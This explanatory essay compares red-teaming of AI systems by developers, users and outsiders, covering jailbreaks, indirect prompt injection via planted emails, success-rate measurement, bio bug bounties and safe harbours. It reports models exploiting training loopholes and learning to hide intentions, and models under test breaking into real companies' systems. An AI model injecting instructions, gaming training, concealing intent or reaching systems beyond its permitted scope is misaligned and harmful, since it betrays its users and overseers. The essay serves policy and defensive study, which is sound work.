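# Distributed red-teaming of AI systems by developers and users

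## What distributed red-teaming is

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to learn how it can. The term came to AI from cybersecurity, where a red team emulates realistic attacks to find weak points and understand what an adversary could do. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry body of large AI developers, applies the term to any structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to its infrastructure.

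Much AI red-teaming has involved the companies that train the models. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), described AI red-teaming as structured testing "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Central testing here means tests that a model's maker runs or commissions, or that a government institute runs, usually before release. Distributed red-teaming is red-teaming by many separate parties, each in its own setting or with its own aims. These parties include firms that build applications on a model, outside researchers and ordinary users. Distributed red-teaming can supplement central testing or replace it.

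### From training to use

An online shop might want an AI agent to handle customer service. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading the results. The shop rents a model from a model developer, the organisation that trained it, and writes a page of standing instructions, called a system prompt. It connects the agent to the shop's inbox and order records, and adds a tool that can issue refunds of up to £50. This makes the shop an application developer, an organisation that runs a product on a model it did not train. This division of labour is common. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that separate organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building.

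| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, training data, safeguards | All of these | Before and after release |
| Contracted outside tester | Model outputs, sometimes reasoning traces, rarely internals | Its own inputs; sometimes filters or fine-tuning | Mostly before release |
| Government institute | As for contracted testers, by agreement with the developer | As for contracted testers | Mostly before release |
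| Application developer (the shop) | Its instructions, tools, records and logs | All of these, plus its own filters | While building and running the product |
| User (the customer) | The agent's replies and visible actions | Its own messages | After release |
| Outsider whose text the agent reads | Possibly nothing | Emails, web pages and documents | After release |

The model developer has the widest view. It holds the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, and it can retrain the model or rebuild the safeguards around it. It must still choose which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues list four: a raw snapshot, a snapshot with some safeguards such as trained refusals, a pre-release version with the surrounding filters added, and the released product. Testing raw snapshots shows early what a model might be capable of, but later changes can make the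 findings obsolete. Only the released product fully represents the safeguards that users encounter, including abuse detection, but users already have access to it when it is tested.

Outside experts can join before that point. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI began recruiting for GPT-4 in August 2022 and brought in 41 researchers and professionals from fields including chemistry, law and education. Their work is still central testing, because the developer chooses the testers and decides which versions they may see.

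Testers differ in how much of a system they can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and may let the tester retrain the model on custom data. White-box access lets the tester see the internal activations and the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. External evaluators often get only black-box access, though this can include versions of the model that customers never get, such as one without safety training or with its filters switched off.

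Government institutes depend on similar arrangements and have little time for testing. According to Anthropic's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues, who argue for wider access, write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run failed tests.

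Unlike these parties, the shop has its refund rules and its customers' records, but if it reaches the model through a paid interface, it can't see the weights or the training data. Its customers can see even less. In NIST's taxonomy, they have "query access", the ability to send messages and see the responses. The taxonomy also lists "resource control", the ability to alter material that the model will read while it works. Anyone who can email the shop has this, even without an account or a purchase.

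### Model and system

A model is the trained network alone, and a system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data, filters and users. Some usage differs slightly. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, by Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI, puts a "product" between the two and includes monitoring and engineering staff in the "system". The paper separates the levels because a safe model can become dangerous when connected to tools such as code execution or payments. In the shop, the bare model can at worst write a sentence that promises a refund, but with the refund tool attached, a similar output moves money. A test of the bare model cannot show whether the agent will refund one order twice, because the bare model has no orders to look up.

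Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related point about deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that a phishing email is an ordinary email except for its malicious link or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They say this argument applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks such as prompt injection, and that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any setting. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This broadly fits the shop example. Training a model to be better at ignoring planted instructions helps every business that rents it, while a £50 ceiling enforced in the shop's payment software protects only that shop, even if it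 switches models.

Microsoft has described how testing a model differed from testing a product in practice. In late 2022, more than 20 of its specialists probed GPT-4 without added safeguards. A second group of more than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the safeguards in place. The second group started from the first group's list of risks and still identified a series of new ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This is Microsoft's description of its own work, and it doesn't say how many risks each round found. The second round also had more people, so the extra effort may explain some of the new findings better than the change from model to product does.

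Charnock and colleagues point out that when evaluators must wait for the commercial release, filters can hide what the underlying model is capable of, and query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. The filters need to be off to test whether a model could help to make a weapon, but on to test whether the shop will lose money.

### What testers look for and how they count it

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Harm need not have occurred, so if the shop's agent would refund the same order once by chat and again by email, it has a flaw from the day it goes live. The policy can also be unwritten, so an agent that reads out one customer's address to another is flawed even if the shop never told it not to.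 An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, so the shop has one when a customer collects both refunds.

Two kinds of attack come up throughout the subject. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should refuse. For example, a customer might use the shop's chat window to extract dangerous instructions unrelated to shopping. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. While looking for a courier's reply in the inbox, the shop's agent might read a stranger's email with instructions to send a refund elsewhere. NIST traces many weaknesses of this kind to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text meant only as information can act as a command.

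Coverage is the share of a system's possible failures that testing has found. If the shop's agent has 40 distinct ways to fail and testers have found 12, coverage is 30%. In practice nobody knows the total, so people either measure coverage against a list drawn up beforehand or estimate the total from the pattern of discoveries.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under a stated rule for what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. This rule can affect the rate more than the system being tested does. Suppose the shop's testers set 20 goals, such as obtaining a refund above the ceiling, and each attempt at any goal works with probability 0.02. One attempt per goal gives an expected rate of 2%. If the testers instead make 100 independent attempts at each goal against the same agent, and count the goal as met when any of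 them works, the expected rate is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^100, or about 87%.

Published studies mix these rules. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that reported rates usually give the fraction of goals met, and they criticize one comparison in which one method had 392 chances per goal and the other had one. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, by submitting 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high randomness setting, with no jailbreak technique. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best technique in an earlier study had scored 88%, although with a somewhat different judge. Wang and colleagues criticize rates that give the fraction of attempts that succeed. A team that makes one successful attack and stops will report 100%, but if it adds 99 failures it will report 1% for an equally vulnerable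 model.

A judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Its mistakes pass into the result. Let α be the true probability of success, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected reported rate is then

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors lower one rate and raise the other. A shop that used those rates to choose its model would be basing the choice on the judge's errors. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to say that one agent is safer than another, though not much to a tester who wants a single working example of a double refund.

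### Building and probing

Distributed red-teaming has two parts, which need different people. In one, application developers build securely and test locally. For example, a shop that deploys an AI agent limits what the refund tool can do, decides which emails the agent may act on, and attacks the agent itself before customers use it. The shop can read the logs and change the design the same afternoon. But it tests only the uses it has thought of, and it may have just two engineers and no security specialist.

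In the other half, users and outsiders probe released products, sometimes at public events or under a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay for reports of qualifying flaws. They bring languages, habits and grievances that the shop did not plan for. They usually cannot see the instructions or the tools, and they cannot repair anything, so their work is useful only if a report reaches someone who can. Getting it there takes triage, the sorting of incoming reports by validity, novelty and urgency. It may also take a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. A customer who gets the shop's agent to misbehave may have found a fault in the shop's instructions, in the rented model, or in both, so it is not always obvious who should receive the report. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out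 where to report flaws.

The hope behind distributed red-teaming is older than language models. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond compared the closed development of most commercial software with the open development of Linux, and argued from Linux's example that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His fuller wording, reproduced in a set of university course notes on the work, is that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be characterised quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. Bug bounties also rely on many people looking for bugs, but pay those who find them.

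Raymond's rule depends on co-developers as well as testers. People who found a bug in Linux could read the source code, find the cause and propose a fix, but the shop's customers can't see the model's weights or the system prompt. The analogy therefore supports the claim that many people will notice more failures, but gives much less support to the claim that one of them will know how to fix them.

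### Three questions

The claim that distributed red-teaming makes AI systems safer runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The shop's double refund suggests that distributed testing finds failures that central testing misses, since no model developer had the shop's order records. But a fair comparison of the two requires the same system, or a similar one, and comparable effort. Microsoft's two rounds on GPT-4 and Bing Chat show how hard it is to hold effort constant. The comparison should also consider whether the missed failures are serious or merely numerous.

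Whether another tester finds a new flaw depends on how rare the remaining flaws are and how differently people search. For example, a thousand customers who all try the same trick on the refund tool find only one flaw between them.

The value of distributed red-teaming depends on whether the findings are reliable and whether anybody acts on them. A shop may receive a hundred reports about its AI system in a week, including duplicates, descriptions of odd but harmless replies, and one report of a way to empty the refund account. If the staff cannot pick out that report, or if only another company can retrain the faulty model, the flaw stays open no matter how many people have seen it.

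## The case for testing in many places

People who favour testing AI systems in many places make four arguments. They argue that nobody can judge most safety questions without knowing how and where people use a system (the context argument), and that users and local experts recognise harms that a developer's list omits (the knowledge argument). They also argue that a company may prefer not to find what it cannot fix (the incentive argument), and that the public should have a say in what counts as a failure (the legitimacy argument). Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest, but advocates often combine them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for instance, lists scale, diversity and independence as the strengths of outside evaluation in a single paragraph.

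### Context

The context argument has two premises. The first is that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts about its use, such as who receives it and what happens next. The second is that those facts are usually unavailable to the model and to anyone who tests it in isolation. If both are true, testing the model in isolation cannot settle most safety questions, and someone who has those facts must do part of the testing.

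Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which a model can't distinguish from an honest one. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the point to attacks with several stages. A model that helps with one stage is given only an ordinary task. The harm comes from combining the stages, which happens only in the attacker's own program.

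Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving a model enough context to judge a user's intent would require extensive access to the user's personal information. That access would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and it would give thieves a new way to steal the data.

*AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse, and even there it admits exceptions. One is a model outputting copyrighted text it has memorised, which is a problem however the text is used. The paper first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader's correction, because a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. The model can only refuse all intimate images. The paper considers that a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. The context argument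 is therefore weaker where refusing a whole category of requests loses little of value. In those cases, a developer can build the safeguard into the model and test it there.

In the phishing example, the application developer is the attacker and has no intention of reporting flaws, so the example alone does not show that application developers should test their products. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from it that defences belong where attacks reach their targets, in email scanners and browser warnings, and that red-teaming should give early warning of what attackers can do with the newest models. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls for AI-assisted red-teaming for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. That testing would happen in many places, but it would mostly cover the ordinary computer systems that an attacker with AI might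 target.

Wang and colleagues argue that testers should work from each AI product's own safety specification, because what counts as safe depends on the product and where it is used. A tool for novelists may need to produce material that a children's maths tutor should refuse. An agent can safely save a password in the browser on a personal computer, but not on a public one. They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, which found that most ignored the setting in which people would use the system.

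Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined, and should not pass automatically to another workflow, customer base or country. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation. They also cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. If findings transfer as poorly as Kalkar and colleagues believe, no central body could test AI in enough of these settings.

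Wang and colleagues concede that one general jailbreak technique can make many products vulnerable at once. A single test of the model could find such a flaw, so a thousand shops would not each have to find it. Researchers could check the context argument by collecting flaws from many deployed agents and trying to reproduce each one on the bare model, or on the model in a standard mock-up of a shop or office. If most of the flaws reappeared, a central tester could have found them, and the argument would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if scores on central tests reliably predicted which products later had incidents.

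### Knowledge

A tester can know every fact about a system and still not recognise a harm. The engineers at the online shop can read all of their agent's replies, but if neither of them knows Polish, they won't notice that it addresses Polish customers in an insulting way. The knowledge argument therefore needs different premises: that testers mostly look for the kinds of harm on a list, that the people who write the list do not share the languages, customs and circumstances of everyone the system affects, and that the people it affects can recognise and describe what the list leaves out.

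*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) makes two criticisms of current practice. First, in-house red-teaming may favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would describe, and the teams may be too alike or know too much about the system they are testing. Second, the popular lists of AI harms are too general to apply directly, because each place where AI is used has its own norms and values. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that AI developers' staff often differ greatly from the people whom AI harms most.

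Kalkar and colleagues, for example, describe a testing framework by their co-author Gabriella Waters that puts people with disabilities on the red team alongside accessibility experts. It also calls for trials in the homes, workplaces and public spaces where people use the tools. A sighted engineer could check that a shop's chat window works with a screen reader, but a blind customer knows from experience which failures make the shop unusable.

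Finding a new kind of harm is different from finding a new route to a known one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers had found in released models by early 2024, including weaknesses that appeared when researchers used languages with little training data. Developers already knew that they did not want their models to help with dangerous requests, and the outsiders found another way to get that help. Findings like this support the claim that a wider range of people will find more flaws. The claim that developers' lists of harms omit whole categories is stronger and needs separate evidence.

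The public exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe could supply only some of that evidence, because of how the organisers set them up. A pilot with NIST in autumn 2024 was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers chose the three scenarios in advance. In one, participants tried to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a good example of a failure that a general list of AI harms would miss, but the organisers thought of it rather than the participants. At a follow-up event, participants worked through six categories from an existing risk list and were also asked to assess the list itself. A third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages, which is closer to the subject of the knowledge argument. Kennedy and colleagues include several members of Humane Intelligence,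 which organised all three exercises, so those members are not neutral about the method.

A sharper test would let users report anything that troubled them, with the reports sorted into categories afterwards. If nearly all the reports fitted the developer's existing categories, the stronger claim would be wrong. It would also count against the argument if an in-house team of the same size found as many kinds of harm in the same time. Some reports might describe behaviour that the developer had already considered and decided to allow, which would show a disagreement about values that better information may not resolve.

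### Incentives

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a developer has good reason to test whether its model gives out dangerous information, because it can avoid bad press by training the model to refuse. They worry instead about misuse that training cannot prevent. If a developer builds the best hacking system it can around its own model, and the system works, the developer cannot stop others from doing the same. It must also admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks, so it would have been better off not running the test.

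A simple sum shows what the argument predicts. Let *q* be the chance that the developer can fix the flaw it is looking for, *B* the benefit of fixing it, *C* the cost of knowing about a flaw it can't fix, and *s* the cost of the search. Looking pays when

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C* + *s*.

If *B* and *C* are both 10 and *s* is 1, the developer gains from looking only if *q* is above 0.55. In-house testing should therefore be thorough only where fixes are likely.

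But *q* depends on what counts as a fix. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than making the model itself safe. It can also delay a release. The incentive problem is worse for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can do none of this once people have downloaded them.

There is little direct evidence that developers avoid bad news. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an OpenAI study of whether a language model helps people obtain information about biological threats. They praise it for comparing the model with ordinary internet access, but object that it left out the harder question of whether AI helps someone get a laboratory, materials and equipment. A company might design such a study because it feared the answer to the harder question, or because it found that question too expensive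 or too dangerous to test.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws comparisons with the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. These companies looked for harm and hid what they found. Their history is a strong reason for outsiders to check what companies publish, but weaker evidence that companies avoid looking for harm. The report also mentions OpenAI research from 2025, in which the company's own reasoning models exploited loopholes in their training and could learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI looked for a problem with no easy fix and published what it found, which is not what the incentive argument would lead us to expect.

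The case for outsiders rests on control as well as motives. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the large developers mostly decide what evaluators test, who the evaluators are, who pays them and what the public learns. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like that of employees. These evaluators may see nearly everything, but they still work at the developer's invitation, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the results have already begun.

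So the incentive argument supports researchers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, and whom it cannot easily shut out. In *A Safe Harbor*, Longpre and colleagues found that, as of early 2024, leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. They also wrote, based on discussions with colleagues, that fear of repercussions gave researchers a reason to choose milder topics, such as text instead of more shocking images. In this way, a developer can influence outside research without paying for it.

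Outside evaluators have interests of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that until recently much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups with funding from a few organisations in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a commercial version of the problem, in which a firm that both sells training data and ranks models has a reason to design tests that favour its clients. Its example is Scale AI, the employer of Wang and colleagues, which evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. Evaluators can also think too much alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the small pool of qualified people shares social circles and views about risk with the developers' staff. The incentive argument therefore supports having several groups with different funders and different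 ideas about what is dangerous, rather than one independent institute.

The case for testing in many places rests on the premise that developers work less hard on attacks they can't prevent than on those they can. The best test would be developers' internal records. If a court or regulator opened them and found equal effort on both kinds of attack, the premise would look wrong. It would be weaker evidence against the premise if independent researchers with the same access and time found no more of the unpreventable attacks than the developers had. And if outsiders' conclusions closely followed their funders' views, there would be little reason to trust them over the developer.

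### Legitimacy

A flaw is a breach of some policy, and somebody has to decide what the policy should be. Suppose the shop's agent flatters lonely customers into long conversations and extra purchases. The shop may consider this a success, but its customers might disagree, and even a perfect count of how often it happens would not settle the disagreement. The legitimacy argument starts from the premises that deciding what counts as failure involves value judgements, and that people who live with the results have a claim to take part in those judgements, even when they know less about the technology than the people who build it.

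There was a similar dispute about democracy in the 1920s, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary citizens could not inform themselves about every question modern government has to answer. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that experts should establish the facts, but thought that government by experts would serve the interests of a few unless everyone else could tell the experts what they needed. On Dewey's view, users are entitled to say that a chatbot's behaviour is unacceptable even if they don't understand how training works.

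*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events. It asks who gets to define problematic AI behaviour, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". A company can treat the public as a resource by inviting thousands of people to attack its model and using their attempts to improve its filters, while its own staff make every decision about what the filters should block. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that the public knows very little about how red-teaming is done, even though developers present it as proof of their responsibility and regulators rely on it.

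Deciding which harms matter can involve setting specific numbers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one involving at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There are reasons to focus scarce government attention on disasters of that size, but no experiment can show that 50 is the right number. Such a threshold also excludes nearly everything that a shop's customers would complain about.

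A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why the public should exercise its influence through red-teaming when it already has legislatures. Kalkar and colleagues themselves want lawmakers to decide which risks require independent evaluation. They also cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, in which 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop the guardrails. If the public prefers to delegate the job, the case for involving it directly is weaker. Supporters can reply that laws have to be written in broad categories, whereas red-teaming produces particular cases, and someone must decide whether each one is a failure. Members of the public can also raise cases that lawmakers did not foresee.

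The legitimacy argument is about who decides, so a public exercise that found no new flaws wouldn't refute it. The argument would matter less if people from many backgrounds agreed with the developer's policies, because it would then make little difference who set them. A record of public exercises that never changed a policy would be a more serious problem, because it would suggest that taking part gives people no real influence. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI* reports a conclusion by Singh and colleagues that red-teaming can do more while a system is still in development than after it has been built. People who first encounter a product after its release can object to it, but the developer has already made the main decisions. Volunteers also don't necessarily speak for everyone else, and the 457 people who enrolled in the NIST pilot were volunteers.

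### What each argument asks for

The context argument supports testing by application developers, because they have the tools, records and instructions that determine what a system can do. The incentive argument supports it much less. A shop cannot retrain the model it rents. If it finds a serious flaw in the model, it may have to withdraw its agent or knowingly keep running something unsafe, so it too might prefer not to look. Kennedy and colleagues write that application developers may be unable or unwilling to test thoroughly, and may simply trust the model beneath their product. Independent researchers are freer to report bad news, but they can't see the shop's order records. The legitimacy argument supports public participation even when the participants find few flaws, because a skilled independent laboratory's findings cannot substitute for that participation.

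Better central testing could also answer some of these arguments more fully than others. A model developer that lacks local knowledge could hire speakers of fifty languages and let them write their own categories of harm, while keeping the work in-house. It can partly answer the context argument by building realistic copies of shops and offices. Hiring does much less to answer the other two arguments, since the developer would still choose the testers and define failure. Someone who accepts only the knowledge argument may therefore want larger and more varied central teams rather than distributed testing.

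Testers outside the developer still depend on the developer for information about the system. Kalkar and colleagues note that organisations using AI know how it behaves in their setting but rarely have the developer's information about how it works. They cite Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside contractor for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits.

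## The case for central testing and the doubts about red-teaming itself

Those who want most testing to stay central can start from *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024), O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*. O'Keefe accepts several of their points but rejects blanket rules about where safety measures belong, and says that finding the best place for each takes skill and care. If some fixes belong in the model, the testing that guides those fixes belongs at the model level too.

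### One repair for many products

Suppose a thousand shops rent the same model, and a certain kind of email makes every shop's agent ignore its instructions. Each shop can block those emails with £500 of an engineer's time. If 600 shops do, they spend £300,000 in total and 400 agents stay vulnerable. If the developer retrains the model instead, and the retraining works, every shop that switches to the new version is protected, including shops that never heard of the problem. A central repair is more valuable when shops are less careful, and Kennedy and colleagues suspect that application developers may simply trust the model. Central testing could also encourage that trust, because a developer that advertises its tests gives shops a reason to skip their own.

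Safety engineers have long worried about parts that many systems share. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish work on the safety of a model ("upstream") from assessing a product where people use it ("downstream"). They describe common cause failures, in which one problem makes several things fail at nearly the same time. If a thousand businesses rent the same model, a flaw in it could make all their products fail together. In traditional safety engineering, analysts need to see the design, so the developer does much of the work and independent people check it. The checkers are generally more independent where a failure could do more harm. In AI, a similar arrangement would leave most of the testing with the company that holds the weights.

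McDermid and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that testing the model will be enough. They have found it difficult in practice to analyse a car part separately from its use, as a safety standard for cars allows. One of the three advised on a flat electric motor that could go at every wheel, at the front wheels and the rear axle, or only at the rear. The analysts had to cover every arrangement, which was more complex than analysing one specific car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer can't list all the products it might be used in, though it can look for a jailbreak that works in every one.

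Developers can also place safeguards at several points. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts them into three layers: the training data, the model's weights or internal workings, and filters on the released system's inputs, outputs and actions. It argues that each layer can fail in its own ways when used alone, and that developers should combine them.

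How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose a model's training fails to stop 100 of 1,000 attacks, and a separate filter also misses 100 of the 1,000. About 10 attacks get past both if the two sets of failures are unrelated, but all 100 do if the filter misses the same attacks as the model. Testing each layer alone would show a 10% failure rate in both cases, so somebody has to test the layers together. The developer can do this for its own training and filters, but only the shop can test a combination that includes its £50 refund limit.

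### Experts, access and timing

Some tests need specialists whom few organisations have. Biologists who can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen are hard to find, and a thousand businesses could not each hire one. According to Ahmad and colleagues, scientists helped OpenAI evaluate how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Government testers may also have classified knowledge of weapons, which they cannot share with volunteers.

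In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government testers check new models for security vulnerabilities before deployment. A week later, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the department had taken the details offline. Secrecy may be unavoidable where the tests draw on classified knowledge, but it leaves the public with little basis for judging them.

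Central testers can also work on versions of a model that have no safeguards, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that these versions have drawbacks. They are non-standard, and the developer may have to prepare them specially. A model that has not been through the later stages of training is also harder to use and less helpful, so testing it may not reveal everything the finished model can do. A central tester who sees only an early version could therefore underestimate the danger.

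The case for testing before release is strongest when even one failure would be unacceptable. Outside testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found a category of requests that bypassed its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. If users had found the gap first, they would have made such pictures before OpenAI could fix it. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testing before release is also the last chance to change every copy, because nobody can recall downloaded copies if users find flaws later.

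McDermid and colleagues raise a related point about Google DeepMind's safety framework, which at one level of protection calls for evidence that incidents will stay below a set number. For harms as severe as a biological attack, they argue, any number above zero would seem highly undesirable. They suggest counting an incident each time an attack triggers a safeguard, when several more safeguards would still have to fail before anyone was harmed. A developer could then learn from near misses, but only if it has several safeguards that don't fail together, which it has to establish before release.

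### Tests that are hard to hand out

A customer who discovers the shop's double refund can show it to the staff at a cost of £50, but a successful test for help with biological weapons may produce the information that the safeguards exist to withhold. The organisers also need a reference answer, which may be dangerous too, and an expert to compare the model's reply with that answer. An open invitation would attract people who want the information as well as people who want to protect it, and anyone could use a published jailbreak until the developer fixed it.

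OpenAI's compromise is to pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, but to vet them first and require secrecy. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced that July for ChatGPT agent, set ten questions about biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the agent to answer all ten from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies, their findings and all communications.

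OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September but also required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, reduced the list to five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In July, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the scheme an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the main prize to $50,000.

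These bounties should produce a wider range of attacks because they bring in attackers from outside the company. But OpenAI still chooses the testers, the questions and the product. With a fixed list of questions, testers can find new routes to harms OpenAI already has in mind, but the prize gives them no reason to look for harms OpenAI overlooked. The bounties also leave the incentive argument largely unanswered, because a tester who thinks OpenAI has ignored a serious finding has signed away the right to talk about it.

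Under these terms, outsiders also cannot learn much from the results. An unclaimed prize might mean that the safeguards are strong, or that only a few people tried. OpenAI might have doubled the prize because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because a jailbreak of a more capable model would be more dangerous. OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the number who succeeded without giving anyone a usable attack.

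### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, four of the largest AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems. This weakens another argument for central testing, that it is safer to run because specialists do it in closed environments. Public competitions also have sandbox rules meant to keep attacks inside a closed test area, but their organizers cannot choose every participant as a developer can.

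On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (*OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In one case they gained access to several hundred rows of live data, and in another, harmful code from a model ran on 15 real systems. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The model changed the other company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google later confirmed that its Gemini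 model had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to a news report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) on his blog.

These incidents weaken the claim that central testing is the safe option. They also show that the access that makes central testing informative can make it dangerous. Anthropic ran its models without the usual filters and monitoring to measure what they could do. It says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic itself found the incidents only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 earlier test runs.

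This does little to support the case for distributed testing. If companies with large security teams failed to contain their agents, a company with two engineers would probably do no better with the same test. Suppose each site running such tests has a 1% chance of a serious escape in a year, independently of the others. With five sites, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With a thousand sites, it is almost certain. The 1% figure is invented, but spreading these tests would add to the danger unless each small site were far more careful than a large one.

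This reasoning applies to tests in which a capable agent tries to break into computers. It applies much less to a shop checking its own refund tool, because the shop's agent has the released model's safeguards and its few tools limit what it can do. The incidents therefore support dividing tests by how much harm they could do if they went wrong. Many people can safely look for double refunds, but attacks by powerful agents with their safeguards off need to be run at a few sites with better security than the developers provided in 2026.

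Contractors complicate the choice between central and distributed testing. The contractor Irregular worked on the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, and the report Willison quotes also links it to incidents OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic says it uses outside partners because they provide independent assessments and more varied test environments than it could build alone. Supporters of distributed testing want it for much the same reasons. But involving another company also made mistakes easier. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left Anthropic's tests with a live internet connection that neither company knew about.

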